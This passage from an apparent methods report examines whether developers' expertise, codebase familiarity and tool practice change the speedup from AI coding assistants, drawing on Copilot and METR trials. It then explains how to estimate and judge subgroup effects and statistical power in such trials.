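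This is an increase in output rather than a reduction in time on a fixed task. If developers spent the same total hours on pull requests of the same size as before, completing 26% more would mean spending about 21% less time on each. But pull requests may have become smaller, and developers may have spent more of the week coding and less on design or helping colleagues. The counts are also very noisy. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in 63% of the weeks in the data.

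The researchers had job levels and hiring dates only for Microsoft, so all the study's findings on experience come from that trial. They split its developers in half by time at the company, by job level and by the number of pull requests completed before the trial. They plotted the confidence intervals without giving their values, but readers can calculate approximate intervals from the p-values for the differences.

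| Split at Microsoft | Gain in pull requests, lower half | Gain, upper half | Difference (points) | Approximate 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | 39% | 13% | 26 | −15 to +67 | 0.21 |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 33 | −10 to +76 | 0.13 |
| Earlier output | 33% | 24% | 9 | −30 to +48 | 0.65 |

The lower half gained more in all three comparisons, and also on commits (which make up pull requests) and builds (attempts to compile the code). But these outcomes overlap and come from the same people, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Each interval is compatible with a large advantage for less experienced developers, no difference, or a modest advantage for more experienced ones.

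Cui and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that the estimates are noisy and not statistically significant at conventional levels, but the abstract omits this warning. The abstract of the version published in *Management Science*, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, likewise states that less experienced developers had "greater productivity gains". Anyone who reads only the abstract could easily take this for an established result.

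A different analysis of the Microsoft trial does produce significant differences. It compares everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it, over the first 29 weeks. The offer raised pull requests by 15% among developers with less time at the company and lowered them by 5% among the rest. By job level, the estimates were +13% for junior developers and −8% for senior ones. These differences reflect both the effect of using Copilot and how many developers chose to use it. By the end of the data, 82% of the newer developers had adopted it, compared with 72% of the longer-serving ones. However, low uptake can only shrink a positive effect towards zero, not make it negative, so either Copilot reduced the output of experienced developers in those weeks or the negative estimates are partly due to chance.

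The estimates in the table also depend on how many developers kept using Copilot. Developers with longer tenure were more likely to stop after the first month, but the analysis counts everyone who tried it as an adopter from then on. This would make Copilot look less useful to experienced developers than it was to those among them who kept using it.

The comparisons do not isolate any one kind of expertise. Time at Microsoft partly measures familiarity with the codebase, and job level is closer to a measure of general skill, but the two probably overlap. The cutoff for time at the company was between two and four years, so a highly skilled engineer who had joined from elsewhere could be in the "short tenure" group. Tool experience cannot have differed much at first, because Copilot had been publicly available for only a few months when the trial started.

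Other studies of programmers also suggest that those with less skill or experience gain more. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a study at ANZ Bank in which about 100 people solved Python exercises with and without Copilot, and those who were less proficient in Python gained most. In a survey of more than 2,000 early Copilot users, junior developers reported larger gains. But the exercises were self-contained, and the survey measured what people believed they had gained.

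### When skill makes AI more useful

Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, argues that a senior developer can quickly spot a flawed suggestion, whereas a junior one may accept it or spend far too long reviewing it. In the cost model, the senior developer therefore has a lower checking time, c. This gives the senior developer a larger speedup only if their checking time is shorter than the junior's by a larger proportion than their time to do the task by hand.

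Whether this outweighs the novice's advantage may depend on how much judgement the AI leaves to its user. *Verified, not generated* (2026) compares studies from several fields and finds that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers when it supplied expertise the weaker ones lacked, or when its output was reliably good. Results were worse when users had to decide for themselves what to accept. Among management consultants, AI helped the weaker ones most on tasks it could do well, but on a task beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. In an experiment in Kenya, entrepreneurs received open-ended advice and had to choose what to act on, and the strongest performers benefited most.

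This account fits the customer support result well, because the assistant drew on thousands of successful chats about similar problems. It is harder to test on programmers, because in one session the same tool can produce both a standard function that anyone could use and a design that only an expert should trust. The account also groups studies whose results were already known, so it needs testing on new cases.

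A trial at Google with 96 developers may be an exception to the pattern of novice programmers gaining more from AI. Developers with AI features finished a realistic C++ task 21% faster on average, although the effect was not significant after the researchers adjusted for proficiency and task familiarity. According to a summary by Borg and colleagues, senior participants were faster with AI than junior ones. This alone would not show that seniors gained more from AI, because they might have been just as far ahead without it.

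Codebase familiarity may also help in some settings. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI's effects on work, concludes that people gain more when they know the project and can accurately judge their own abilities. But participants in METR's trial knew their projects very well and were slower with AI. Familiarity could raise the gain for someone who knows just enough to direct the tool, and lower it for someone who knows the code so well that there is little left to speed up. No trial described here covers enough levels of familiarity to test this.

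### Practice with AI tools

Experience with AI tools is the kind of expertise most likely to raise the speedup, but there is little direct evidence for this. The largest figure comes from *Echoes of AI*, a late 2024 experiment whose participants were mostly professional developers. In its first phase, 39 people added a feature to a Java web application with AI and 37 without it. The median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI, a speedup of about 1.44x. For habitual AI users, the researchers estimated a speedup of 55.9%. This probably means 55.9% less time, or 2.27x, because the researchers report their other effects on speed as changes in completion time. If it instead means a faster rate of work, the speedup is only 1.56x.

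Neither figure comes from a randomized comparison. The researchers put people who preferred working with AI in the AI group and drew the other group from the remaining volunteers. They randomized only the second phase, in which new participants extended the finished code without AI. People who prefer AI may differ from others in speed, enthusiasm or patience. About a third of each group completed the task, and those who finished may not be typical of those who signed up. Only 16 of the AI users used it habitually.

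The statistical model may also have contributed to the higher figure. In their analysis of the second phase, Borg and colleagues assumed a steady relationship between AI experience and the effect of using AI, with an effect closer to zero for less experienced users. If they made the same assumption in the first phase, it partly built in a larger effect for habitual users. The 55.9% figure shows that habitual users in the study did well with AI, but it doesn't show that practice was the cause.

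A developer can have one kind of expertise without another. One participant had 30 years of experience in software development but had not used Java for 15 years and had never worked with Spring Boot, the application's framework. This developer, a habitual AI user, left nearly all the coding to Cursor and took four and a half hours. The developer believed that the task would have taken much longer without AI, and that long experience had been important for recognising poor code and dead ends. High general skill and tool experience combined with no codebase familiarity should produce a large speedup, but its size here is unknown because there was no comparison.

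METR's trial randomized AI access but not how much practice developers had with Cursor. Becker and colleagues found no clear trend in the effect over the first 50 hours of Cursor use. They found a speedup beyond 50 hours, but it was based on one developer. Participants averaged about 15 tasks each, roughly half of them with AI, so this is a very small sample. That developer may have learned to use Cursor well, or may have kept using it because it suited their work.

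The trial was also too short to show the effect of longer practice. AI-allowed tasks took about 17 hours per participant on average, so someone new to Cursor would normally have finished with well under 50 hours of experience with it. The lack of a trend before 50 hours suggests that a few hours of practice would not have removed the slowdown, but it does not rule out a benefit after several months.

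The company trials of Copilot also leave open whether developers gain more from the tool as they learn to use it. When Cui and colleagues compared developers before and after adoption, without relying on the random assignment, the gain in pull requests rose from 2% in the first three months to 11% later. The rise may reflect learning, but developers chose when to adopt, and the tool may have improved in the meantime. The estimates that do rely on random assignment were 32% for both periods, but their standard errors were 18 and 22 points, so the gain could have risen or fallen substantially between the periods.

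### How ceilings and quality standards can favour novices

AI can appear to help novices more even when it is equally useful to everyone. One reason is that some parts of a task take the same time for everyone. If a task includes a 20-minute test run, a novice might need 120 minutes in total and an expert 40. If AI halves the time each spends on everything except the test run, the novice takes 70 minutes and the expert 30, which are speedups of 1.71x and 1.33x. In customer support, the time customers take to read and type replies may similarly reduce the measured speedup for the best workers.

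Scores can have a ceiling too. The support workers resolved 82% of issues on average before they had the assistant, and a worker who already resolves nearly all of them has little room to improve. A coding test with a maximum mark has the same problem. Harder tasks would give experts room to show a gain, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Novices tend to gain more on such tasks, and the evidence on complex ones is mixed. The impression that AI favours novices may therefore come partly from the tasks researchers chose.

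A quality standard that only experts apply can have a larger effect than either kind of ceiling. Suppose a change takes a novice 120 minutes and an expert 60 without AI, including the tests and documentation the project requires. With AI, both have a working draft after 10 minutes. The novice spends 15 minutes checking that it runs and submits it, for a speedup of 4.8x. The expert spends 40 minutes bringing it up to the project's standard, for a speedup of 1.2x. If a reviewer returns the novice's draft and the corrections take an hour, the novice's total rises to 85 minutes and the speedup falls to 1.41x. If the reviewer makes the corrections instead, the novice's speedup stays at 4.8x, but the corrections take up the reviewer's time.

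del Rio-Chanona and colleagues raise a related concern about novices' gains in experiments, some of which may come from "passive pasting", or submitting AI output without changing it. A company might still value output that nobody had to edit, provided it was good enough. But the gain would then measure what the AI can do alone, and the novice's contribution would be small.

METR's trial counted the time programmers spent on corrections after review, so submitting code early could not hide much of that work. Microsoft's pull request counts do not include reviewers' time, but there is little sign that junior developers there used Copilot to submit worse code. Reviewers approved about 10% more of the pull requests by developers who used it, and the share of builds that succeeded did not fall among developers with less time at the company. At Accenture, build success fell by 17%, but the researchers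 had no data on developers' experience there.

Extra reviewing could also help explain why senior developers at Microsoft seemed to produce less when offered Copilot. The company assigned access by team for most participants, so senior developers with access often had junior teammates who had it too. If those teammates submitted more pull requests, the senior developers may have had more to review and less time to write their own code. This is speculation, and chance is at least as likely an explanation.

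### From software developers to AI researchers

Most of these studies tested professional developers or support workers, so conclusions about AI researchers rest largely on analogy. The reproduction experiment by Nadgir and colleagues timed researchers, but its five participants were too few to show whether more experienced people gained more from the agent. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers covers more people but relies on their own estimates.

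Even for developers, nobody can simply combine the existing studies into a reliable estimate of the effect at each level of experience. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures related to productivity. A typical study used five. They judged it infeasible to pool the effect sizes statistically. They also found that researchers do not systematically analyse confounding factors, such as differences between participants that could explain a result.

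The evidence on codebase familiarity probably carries over best, though not to all of a researcher's work. Someone who has maintained a large training system for years resembles METR's programmers, but is closer to a newcomer when adapting another group's code, which they may be doing the next day. Much research code is also new and short-lived, so even its author may have known it for only a few weeks. A researcher's job title is a poor guide to how well they know the code they are working on.

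The customer support result carries over less well to research. The assistant could pass on good practice because many workers had solved similar problems before. An AI tool may do the same for a junior researcher who needs to configure a training run or plot results. But a researcher deciding which experiment to run is more like the Kenyan entrepreneurs, who had to choose among open-ended suggestions. If the comparison holds, junior researchers would gain most on routine engineering and senior researchers on open-ended work, and the average difference between the groups would depend on how each divides its time between the two.

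Differing quality standards may also distort comparisons more in research than in software projects with strict reviews. Reviewers of a mature software project are likely to notice a missing test, but a mistake in how an experiment selects its data may go unnoticed, especially if the result looks plausible. An inexperienced researcher who accepts the AI's code without checking the data would therefore appear to get a larger speedup than an experienced one who checks it. The harm from the mistake might become clear only weeks later, after other people had built on the result.

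It is also uncertain how expertise affects speedup with newer tools. The company trials tested an autocomplete tool from 2022 and 2023, and *Echoes of AI* took place before coding agents were common. When an agent writes most of the code, a person's programming speed matters less. This could increase the advantage of experts, who know what to ask for and can recognise a wrong answer. But an agent that can explore an unfamiliar codebase and run its own tests also supplies some of the knowledge that novices lack, which would favour novices.

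## Estimating subgroup effects without being misled

METR compared familiar and unfamiliar tasks by extending the regression it used to estimate the average effect. Analysts can do the same for almost any split of the tasks or the people. Some splits will show a difference by chance, and others will show one that the analysis created.

### The interaction regression

Becker and colleagues estimate subgroup effects with this equation:

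log(time) = α + β1 × AI + β2 × X + β3 × (AI × X) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 or 0, as before, and X marks the subgroup. In the comparison by task experience, it is 1 for tasks that the programmer rated 4 or 5 (familiar) and 0 for the others. The product AI × X is therefore 1 only for familiar tasks with AI. For tasks with the same forecast, the equation gives these average log times, leaving out the forecast term:

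| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks (X = 0) | α | α + β1 | β1 |
| Familiar tasks (X = 1) | α + β2 | α + β1 + β2 + β3 | β1 + β3 |

β2 is the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks when nobody uses AI. If an analyst left it out, the equation would attribute part of that general difference to AI. β3 is the interaction, the difference between the two effects in the last column.

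Suppose β1 is −0.22 and β3 is 0.30. On unfamiliar tasks, the change in completion time is exp(−0.22) − 1, or 20% less time. On familiar tasks it is exp(−0.22 + 0.30) − 1, or 8% more. Exp(0.30) is 1.35, the ratio of the two time multipliers (1.08 / 0.80). The coefficients must be added before they are converted to percentages, because adding −20% and +35% would incorrectly give +15%.

The coefficient δ measures how actual times rise with the forecasts. If δ is 1, tasks with twice the forecast take twice as long on average. Without the forecast term, all the variation in task length would count as chance error. The correlation between forecast and actual times without AI was about 0.6. If it is similar on the log scale, the forecast accounts for 36% of the variance, and including it reduces the standard error by about a fifth, as much as having 56% more tasks would. Adjusting for difficulty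 matters more for subgroup effects than for the average effect, because chance imbalances in difficulty tend to be larger in small subgroups.

An interaction can appear on one scale but not another. If AI cuts a 30-minute task to 24 minutes and a two-hour task to 96, it saves 20% of the time on both, so there is no interaction on the log scale. But it saves four times as many minutes on the longer task. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) therefore ask users of their manual for judging subgroup claims in medical trials, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, to choose one measure of the effect before they start.

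### Testing the difference itself

An analyst who wants to know whether AI helps more with unfamiliar tasks has to test β3. Testing each group separately only checks whether AI has any effect in that group. The two invented trials below show how much the results of these tests can differ. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.11 on the log scale. The difference between the groups has a standard error of √(0.11² + 0.11²) = 0.156, because it includes the chance errors of both estimates. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true value were zero. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

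| Invented trial | Effect on unfamiliar tasks | Effect on familiar tasks | Difference (β3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | −0.24 (21% less time), p = 0.03 | −0.16 (15% less time), p = 0.15 | 0.08, p = 0.61 |
| Trial B | −0.18 (16% less time), p = 0.10 | 0.18 (20% more time), p = 0.10 | 0.36, p = 0.02 |

In trial A, the effect is significant for unfamiliar tasks but not for familiar ones. The two estimates are close, though, and the difference could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't show that AI helps only with unfamiliar work. In trial B, neither effect is significant but the difference between them is.

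The pattern in trial A is common even when AI helps both groups equally. If each group's test has a 50% chance of detecting the effect, exactly one of the two tests will be significant in half of all trials. For this reason, Schandelmaier and colleagues consider it "of little use" to show that an effect is significant in one subgroup and not in another. Their rule of thumb for papers that don't report β3 is that if the two groups' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, the p-value for the difference must be below 0.05. The intervals can also overlap when the p-value is below 0.05, as they do in trial B.

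### Many subgroups and chosen cutoffs

When no real difference exists, a single test at the 5% level still gives a false positive 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Counting a difference as real only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 brings that chance back to about 5%, but makes real differences much harder to detect.

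Medical trials show how subgroup results can mislead. In ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin, researchers split patients by star sign to demonstrate the problem. Aspirin appeared to slightly harm patients born under Gemini or Libra and to help everyone else a lot. Schandelmaier and colleagues also describe a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries, in which the researchers checked more than 20 patient characteristics. The operation seemed to help less if patients took only low-dose aspirin, but a later trial that randomized the aspirin dose found the opposite.

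METR's early-2025 trial has the same weakness. To look for causes of the slowdown, Becker and colleagues split the data by about ten characteristics, including task experience, earlier use of several AI tools and the month work started. They caution that they are "not powered for statistically significant multiple comparisons when subsetting our data".

Choosing a cutoff can also involve multiple tests, although papers rarely count them. The rating of task experience has five levels, so an analyst could divide it in four places and report whichever gives the largest gap. Researchers in a breast cancer trial that Schandelmaier and colleagues cite openly searched for the cutoff with the largest difference between patients with low and high scores on a genetic measure. Becker and colleagues chose their cutoff to make the groups similar in size, which is much safer, though not as good as fixing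 it before the trial.

Dividing a scale into two groups also wastes information, because it treats a rating of 1 the same as a rating of 3. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a 2026 review of medical research, therefore recommends analysing such variables on their original scale. For task experience, X would be the rating itself, and β3 would be the change in AI's effect for each extra point. If β3 were 0.1, the ratio of time with AI to time without it would be exp(0.4) = 1.49 times as high for a rating of 5 as for a rating of 1. Using the rating this way works only if the effect changes fairly steadily along the scale, which a plot can help check.

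### Groups that AI access has changed

If AI can affect which tasks fall into a subgroup, random assignment does not make the tasks with and without AI in that subgroup comparable. In an intensive care example from Schandelmaier and colleagues, strict control of blood sugar seemed to raise mortality among patients who stayed less than three days and lower it among those who stayed longer. But the treatment also shortened stays. Patients without it had to be healthier to leave within three days, so the short-stay groups were not comparable.

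Splitting tasks by how long they actually took creates the same problem. Suppose a trial has tasks that would take 60, 80, 120 and 160 minutes without AI, with equal numbers of each in both conditions, and AI shortens every task by 25%. With AI, they take 45, 60, 90 and 120 minutes. An analyst classes tasks that took under 100 minutes as short and the rest as long. Short tasks average 70 minutes without AI and 65 with it, an apparent saving of 7%. Long tasks average 140 minutes without AI and 120 with it, an apparent saving of 14%. Both figures are far below the true 25%, and they differ only because AI moves the 120-minute tasks into the short group. Splitting tasks by their forecast time without AI would avoid this.

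Some of METR's comparisons carry this risk. METR asked programmers after the trial whether they had used AI more than usual and whether AI had led them to expand their tasks, so the answers may partly reflect how the work with AI went. Hours of Cursor experience have a similar problem, because they include time spent on AI-allowed tasks during the trial, and AI changed how long those tasks took. The ratings of task experience avoid this problem because the programmers gave them before the coin flip.

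### Several tasks from each person

METR's early-2025 trial had 246 tasks but only 16 programmers. CMU Statistics' *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a data exercise based on the trial, suggests using a hierarchical or random-effects model because each programmer contributed many tasks.

In the first version of their paper, Becker and colleagues reported homoskedastic standard errors, which are correct if chance errors have the same spread on every task and are unrelated across tasks. They found that allowing for unequal spread made almost no difference. In the revised version, they use standard errors that allow for it, but these still assume that errors are unrelated across tasks.

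This probably matters little for the average effect, because every programmer worked under both conditions. In the revised paper, standard errors that allow for correlated errors across each programmer's tasks gave similar results. Repeatedly resampling the programmers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval.

The danger is much greater for traits that vary only between programmers, such as earlier experience with Cursor, because all of one person's tasks belong to the same group. If AI suits that person for some other reason, all of their tasks will seem to support the same conclusion about Cursor experience.

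A rough calculation shows how misleading this can be. METR's confidence interval implies that the chance error on a task has a standard deviation of about 0.62 on the log scale. Suppose 16 programmers each complete 16 tasks, half with AI. The estimate of AI's effect for one programmer has a standard error of 0.62 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.31. Now compare eight programmers who have used Cursor with eight who have not:

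- If all the tasks were independent, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 0.31 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.155.
- If AI's true effect also varies between programmers, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correct standard error is √(0.31² + 0.3²) × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.216.

An analyst who used the smaller standard error would find a significant difference in roughly 15% of trials even if Cursor experience had no effect. Collecting more tasks from the same programmers would raise this rate, because the smaller standard error would keep shrinking while the differences between programmers remained.

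METR's result for long Cursor experience shows how much a subgroup estimate can depend on one person. After publication, a second programmer told METR that they had misreported their Cursor experience and had started with over 100 hours. Including that programmer's tasks would cut the apparent speedup after 50 hours of Cursor use from about 25% to roughly zero.

A simple precaution is to estimate one effect per programmer and compare those estimates. A comparison by Cursor experience in METR's trial would then have seven people in one group and nine in the other, which shows more accurately how little data there is.

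### Random slopes and partial pooling

A random-slopes model goes further by letting AI's effect differ from person to person:

log(time) = α + u_i + (β + v_i) × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here the random intercept, u_i, measures how slow or fast programmer i is relative to their forecasts. The random slope, v_i, is the difference between AI's effect on that programmer and the average effect, β. The model treats the slopes as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation, τ, that the analyst estimates from the data. To test whether AI's effect varies with a trait X, such as Cursor experience, while allowing for other differences between programmers, the analyst adds X and AI × X to this equation.

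The model also gives an estimate for each programmer through partial pooling, which pulls noisy individual estimates towards the common average. In a simplified form:

pooled estimate = β + w × (own estimate − β), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

and s is the standard error of the programmer's own estimate. If the estimate is very noisy, w is close to 0 and the programmer gets roughly the average. If it is precise, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves.

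Suppose the average effect is −0.07, or 7% less time, and τ is 0.2. The estimate from one programmer's own tasks is −0.60, or 45% less time. With 16 tasks, s is 0.31 and w is 0.29, so the pooled estimate is −0.23, or about 20% less time. With 80 tasks, s falls to 0.14 and w rises to 0.67, which gives the programmer's own tasks more weight and moves the pooled estimate to −0.43, or 35% less time.

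Pooling is especially useful when an analyst wants to pick out the largest effect. Suppose AI shortened work by exactly 7% for each of 57 programmers, and each completed 14 tasks with the same chance error as above. Chance alone would typically make the unpooled estimates range from more than 50% less time for one programmer to about twice as much time for another.

Analysts can use partial pooling for types of task as well as for people, but τ is hard to estimate from a handful of groups. One solution is to use information from other studies. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses collections of earlier randomized trials to estimate how much effects usually vary between whole studies, then applies that estimate to METR's trial. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that those earlier trials resemble studies of AI.

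However, pooling will probably underestimate the speedup for a programmer who benefits exceptionally from AI but completes few tasks.

### A reanalysis of METR's late-2025 data

METR's follow-up provided a larger dataset for such analyses, covering 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD used it to look for differences in speedup between tasks and between programmers. The table gives the results, with speedups expressed as reductions in time taken.

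| TFD's estimate | Less time with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 6% | 1.06x |
| Predicted saving below 60 minutes | 5% | 1.05x |
| Predicted saving of 60 minutes or more | 12% | 1.14x |
| Average in the random-slopes model | 7% | 1.08x |
| Programmer with the largest estimate | 25% | 1.33x |

To compare tasks, TFD used programmers' forecasts, made before random assignment, of how long each task would take with and without AI. The raw difference between the forecasts gave odd results, so TFD split the tasks at a predicted saving of 60 minutes. TFD reports choosing this cutoff partly because larger thresholds seemed to widen the gap. That suited its aim of getting a high figure for a rough calculation about tasks that programmers had kept out of the trial, but it makes 12% and 5% a poor guide to how much AI's effect differs between tasks.

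TFD gives no standard errors or confidence intervals. METR's intervals for the returning programmers and the new recruits imply a standard error of about 0.06 for the whole sample. A difference between two subgroups would have a standard error at least twice as large, about 0.12. TFD's gap is only 0.08 on the log scale, so chance could easily explain it, even before accounting for the choice of cutoff.

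A cutoff in minutes also mixes AI's expected benefit with task length. A ten-hour task with a predicted saving of 10% falls into the high-benefit group, while a 50-minute task with a predicted saving of 90% does not. The ratio of the two forecasts would separate benefit from length and better suit a model of log times.

The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the 25% figure also needs caution. It is a pooled estimate from the random-slopes model, which makes it more credible than a raw one. If TFD's model is right, pooling removes most of the exaggeration. But τ is uncertain, and if its estimate is too high, pooling won't pull the extreme estimates far enough toward the average. The programmer may also have worked on tasks that suited AI, and the model does not adjust for this because it leaves out the split by predicted saving. TFD presents the analysis as descriptive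 and does not offer any of the numbers as a best guess.

### Deciding whether to believe a subgroup claim

Readers can use ICEMAN to weigh these problems together. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020) describes how its developers reduced 36 candidate criteria from the medical literature to five main questions for randomized trials. Each question has four possible answers, from definitely reducing credibility to definitely increasing it. An unclear answer usually counts as probably reducing it. The table applies the questions to METR's finding that AI slowed programmers more on familiar tasks. The ratings involve judgement, so another reader might rate one or two differently.

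| Question | METR's familiarity finding | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | They call familiarity an "a priori" possible cause, but analysed the causes to explain a surprising result | Unclear |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Novices gained more in customer support and perhaps at Microsoft, but those results concern people, not tasks | Some support |
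| Does a test of β3 make chance unlikely? | The text calls the evidence moderate but gives no p-value for β3 | Unclear |
| Did the researchers test few characteristics, or adjust for the number? | They tested about ten, and call the analysis speculative | Definitely reduces it |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cutoffs? | They split a five-point rating to balance the groups | Probably reduces it |

For the question about chance, ICEMAN uses thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 instead of a single limit. For the number of characteristics, it gives the best rating only to analyses that tested three or fewer, or adjusted for the number, and have a protocol confirming this.

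The manual suggests that one answer that definitely reduces credibility should usually limit the overall rating to moderate. Given three more weak answers, a low rating seems fair for the familiarity finding, which in ICEMAN means a 25–50% probability that the difference is real. The advice for such cases is to use the overall effect for both groups and note the uncertainty. METR has published the data, so anyone could test β3 with the full five-point rating and resolve at least one of the unclear answers.

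ICEMAN may be too strict for AI tools. Its developers think most subgroup claims in medicine are probably false, and acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary. The cost model for tasks gives better reasons to expect AI's effect to vary. So it is reasonable to believe that familiarity matters but to put little trust in METR's estimate of how much.

The slowdown shrank as programmers' predicted time savings rose, and this finding does better on several of these questions. The expected direction was obvious, and Schandelmaier and colleagues count such a steady trend as extra support. TFD's estimates from newer data go in the same direction, but the gap is small compared with its likely error, and ten of the 57 programmers had also taken part in the first trial.

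## How much power is lost when a trial is split

Becker and colleagues' warning about low statistical power can be made more exact by using a trial's published confidence interval to estimate how large a difference between groups the trial could have missed. The figures below are calculated from METR's published intervals and are not results that METR reported. Unless stated otherwise, they assume equal group sizes and chance errors that are unrelated across tasks. Both assumptions raise the estimated power, so real comparisons usually have less.

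### From a confidence interval to a standard error

The 95% interval in METR's early-2025 trial runs from +2% to +39%, or from 0.020 to 0.329 on the log scale. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the standard error is the interval's width, 0.31, divided by 3.92, or about 0.079.

Suppose an analyst divides the tasks into two halves, such as familiar and unfamiliar ones. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so the estimate for each half has a standard error of 0.079 × √2 = 0.112. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √(0.112² + 0.112²) = 0.158, twice the 0.079 for all the tasks together.

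The same result follows from counting tasks. Suppose a trial has N tasks, half of them done with AI, and the chance error on each task has a standard deviation of σ. The average effect compares two groups of N/2 tasks, and its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction compares four groups of N/4 tasks (familiar and unfamiliar, with and without AI), and its standard error is 4σ/√N. With 246 tasks and σ at 0.62, these formulas give the same 0.079 and 0.158.

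### The smallest difference that METR's trial could detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a given probability, called its power and usually set at 80%. At the usual 5% level, a result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

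| Comparison in a trial like METR's | Standard error (log scale) | Smallest detectable ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Time with and without AI, all tasks | 0.079 | 1.25 |
| Time with and without AI, one half of the tasks | 0.112 | 1.37 |
| AI's effect in one half compared with the other half | 0.158 | 1.56 |
| Time with and without AI, one of five equal task types | 0.177 | 1.64 |
| AI's effect on one of five types compared with another | 0.250 | 2.01 |

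In the first row, a ratio of 1.25 means tasks take 25% longer with AI, or 20% less time if AI speeds them up. In the rows that compare AI's effect between groups, the ratio is one speedup factor divided by the other. If AI's speedup factor were 0.84x for familiar tasks, it would have to be at least 1.31x for unfamiliar tasks for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five task types, if the factor for one type were 0.84x, the factor for another would have to be about 1.69x for the same chance of detection.

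Even the average slowdown of 19% was smaller than the 25% in the table. If the true effect were exactly 19%, a repeat of the trial would have about a 60% chance of finding a significant result. A subgroup of the trial would have a lower chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Five task types also allow ten pairwise comparisons. Dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by ten gives 0.005, the same threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel causal claims. At that threshold, the true effect must be about 3.65 standard errors from zero for 80% power. The smallest detectable ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.33 for the whole trial, from 1.56 to 1.78 when comparing two halves, and from 2.01 to about 2.5 when comparing two of the five task types.

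Splitting a trial into unequal groups loses more power than splitting it evenly. If a fraction p of the tasks belongs to one of two groups, the standard error of the difference is 0.079 / √(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when p is one half. If only a tenth of METR's tasks had been unfamiliar, the standard error would have been 0.263, and the smallest detectable ratio would have been 2.1. Even a large trial can therefore provide little information about a kind of work that few of its participants did.

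Very large differences are still easy to detect. In the invented week from the first section, AI sped up experiment scaffolding by 4x and slowed work on familiar core code to 0.84x. That difference is nearly ten standard errors in a trial the size of METR's. About 20 tasks would detect it with 80% power, or a few more after correcting for the small sample. The loss of power matters most for moderate differences, such as 1.2x on one type of task and 1.5x on another, which could still change how a research team plans its work.

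### The rules of 4 and 16

When a trial is split, the estimated interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so an interaction as large as the average effect needs four times as much data for the same power. An interaction half as large needs 16 times as much. In general, the required sample is (2/r)² times the original, where r is the interaction divided by the average effect.

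The statistician Andrew Gelman popularised the larger figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Medical researchers had already tested such rules in simulated trials. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) found that a trial with 80% power to detect the overall effect had only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) warned that the "rule of four" may be too optimistic because interactions are often smaller than the overall effect. Detecting an interaction less than a fifth the size of the overall effect required a sample at least 100 times as large.

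The table applies the formula to a trial like METR's, with 246 tasks. The average effect is a 20% reduction in time, which is just large enough to detect with 80% power.

| Interaction relative to average effect | Less time with AI in each group | Chance of detecting the interaction with 246 tasks | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0% and 36% | 80% | 246 |
| Equal | 10% and 28% | 29% | 984 |
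| Half as large | 15% and 24% | 10% | 3,936 |
| One fifth as large | 18% and 22% | 5% | 24,600 |

If AI helps one group and does nothing for the other, the interaction is twice the average effect, and detecting it takes no more data than detecting the average. If AI helps one group and slows the other, the interaction can be easier to detect than the average. A trial needs more data to detect the interaction when AI helps both groups but helps one somewhat more.

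Gelman chose one half as a reasonable default for psychology and medicine, where researchers usually study variations on a fairly stable effect. Some readers of his post doubted there was any general reason to expect this ratio, and he replied that it depends on the application. His later post, *“You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction,” explained* (2023), shows that the multiple falls to 4 or 1 under other plausible patterns.

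The definition of the main effect also matters. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a researcher who has found an effect in one setting and wants to show that it is 70% smaller in another. The second study needs eight times as many participants as the first. The formula also gives about eight, or (2/0.7)², if r is the expected reduction divided by the effect in the original setting. The same calculation would apply to a team that had measured a speedup only on unfamiliar code and now wanted to show that it was smaller on familiar code.

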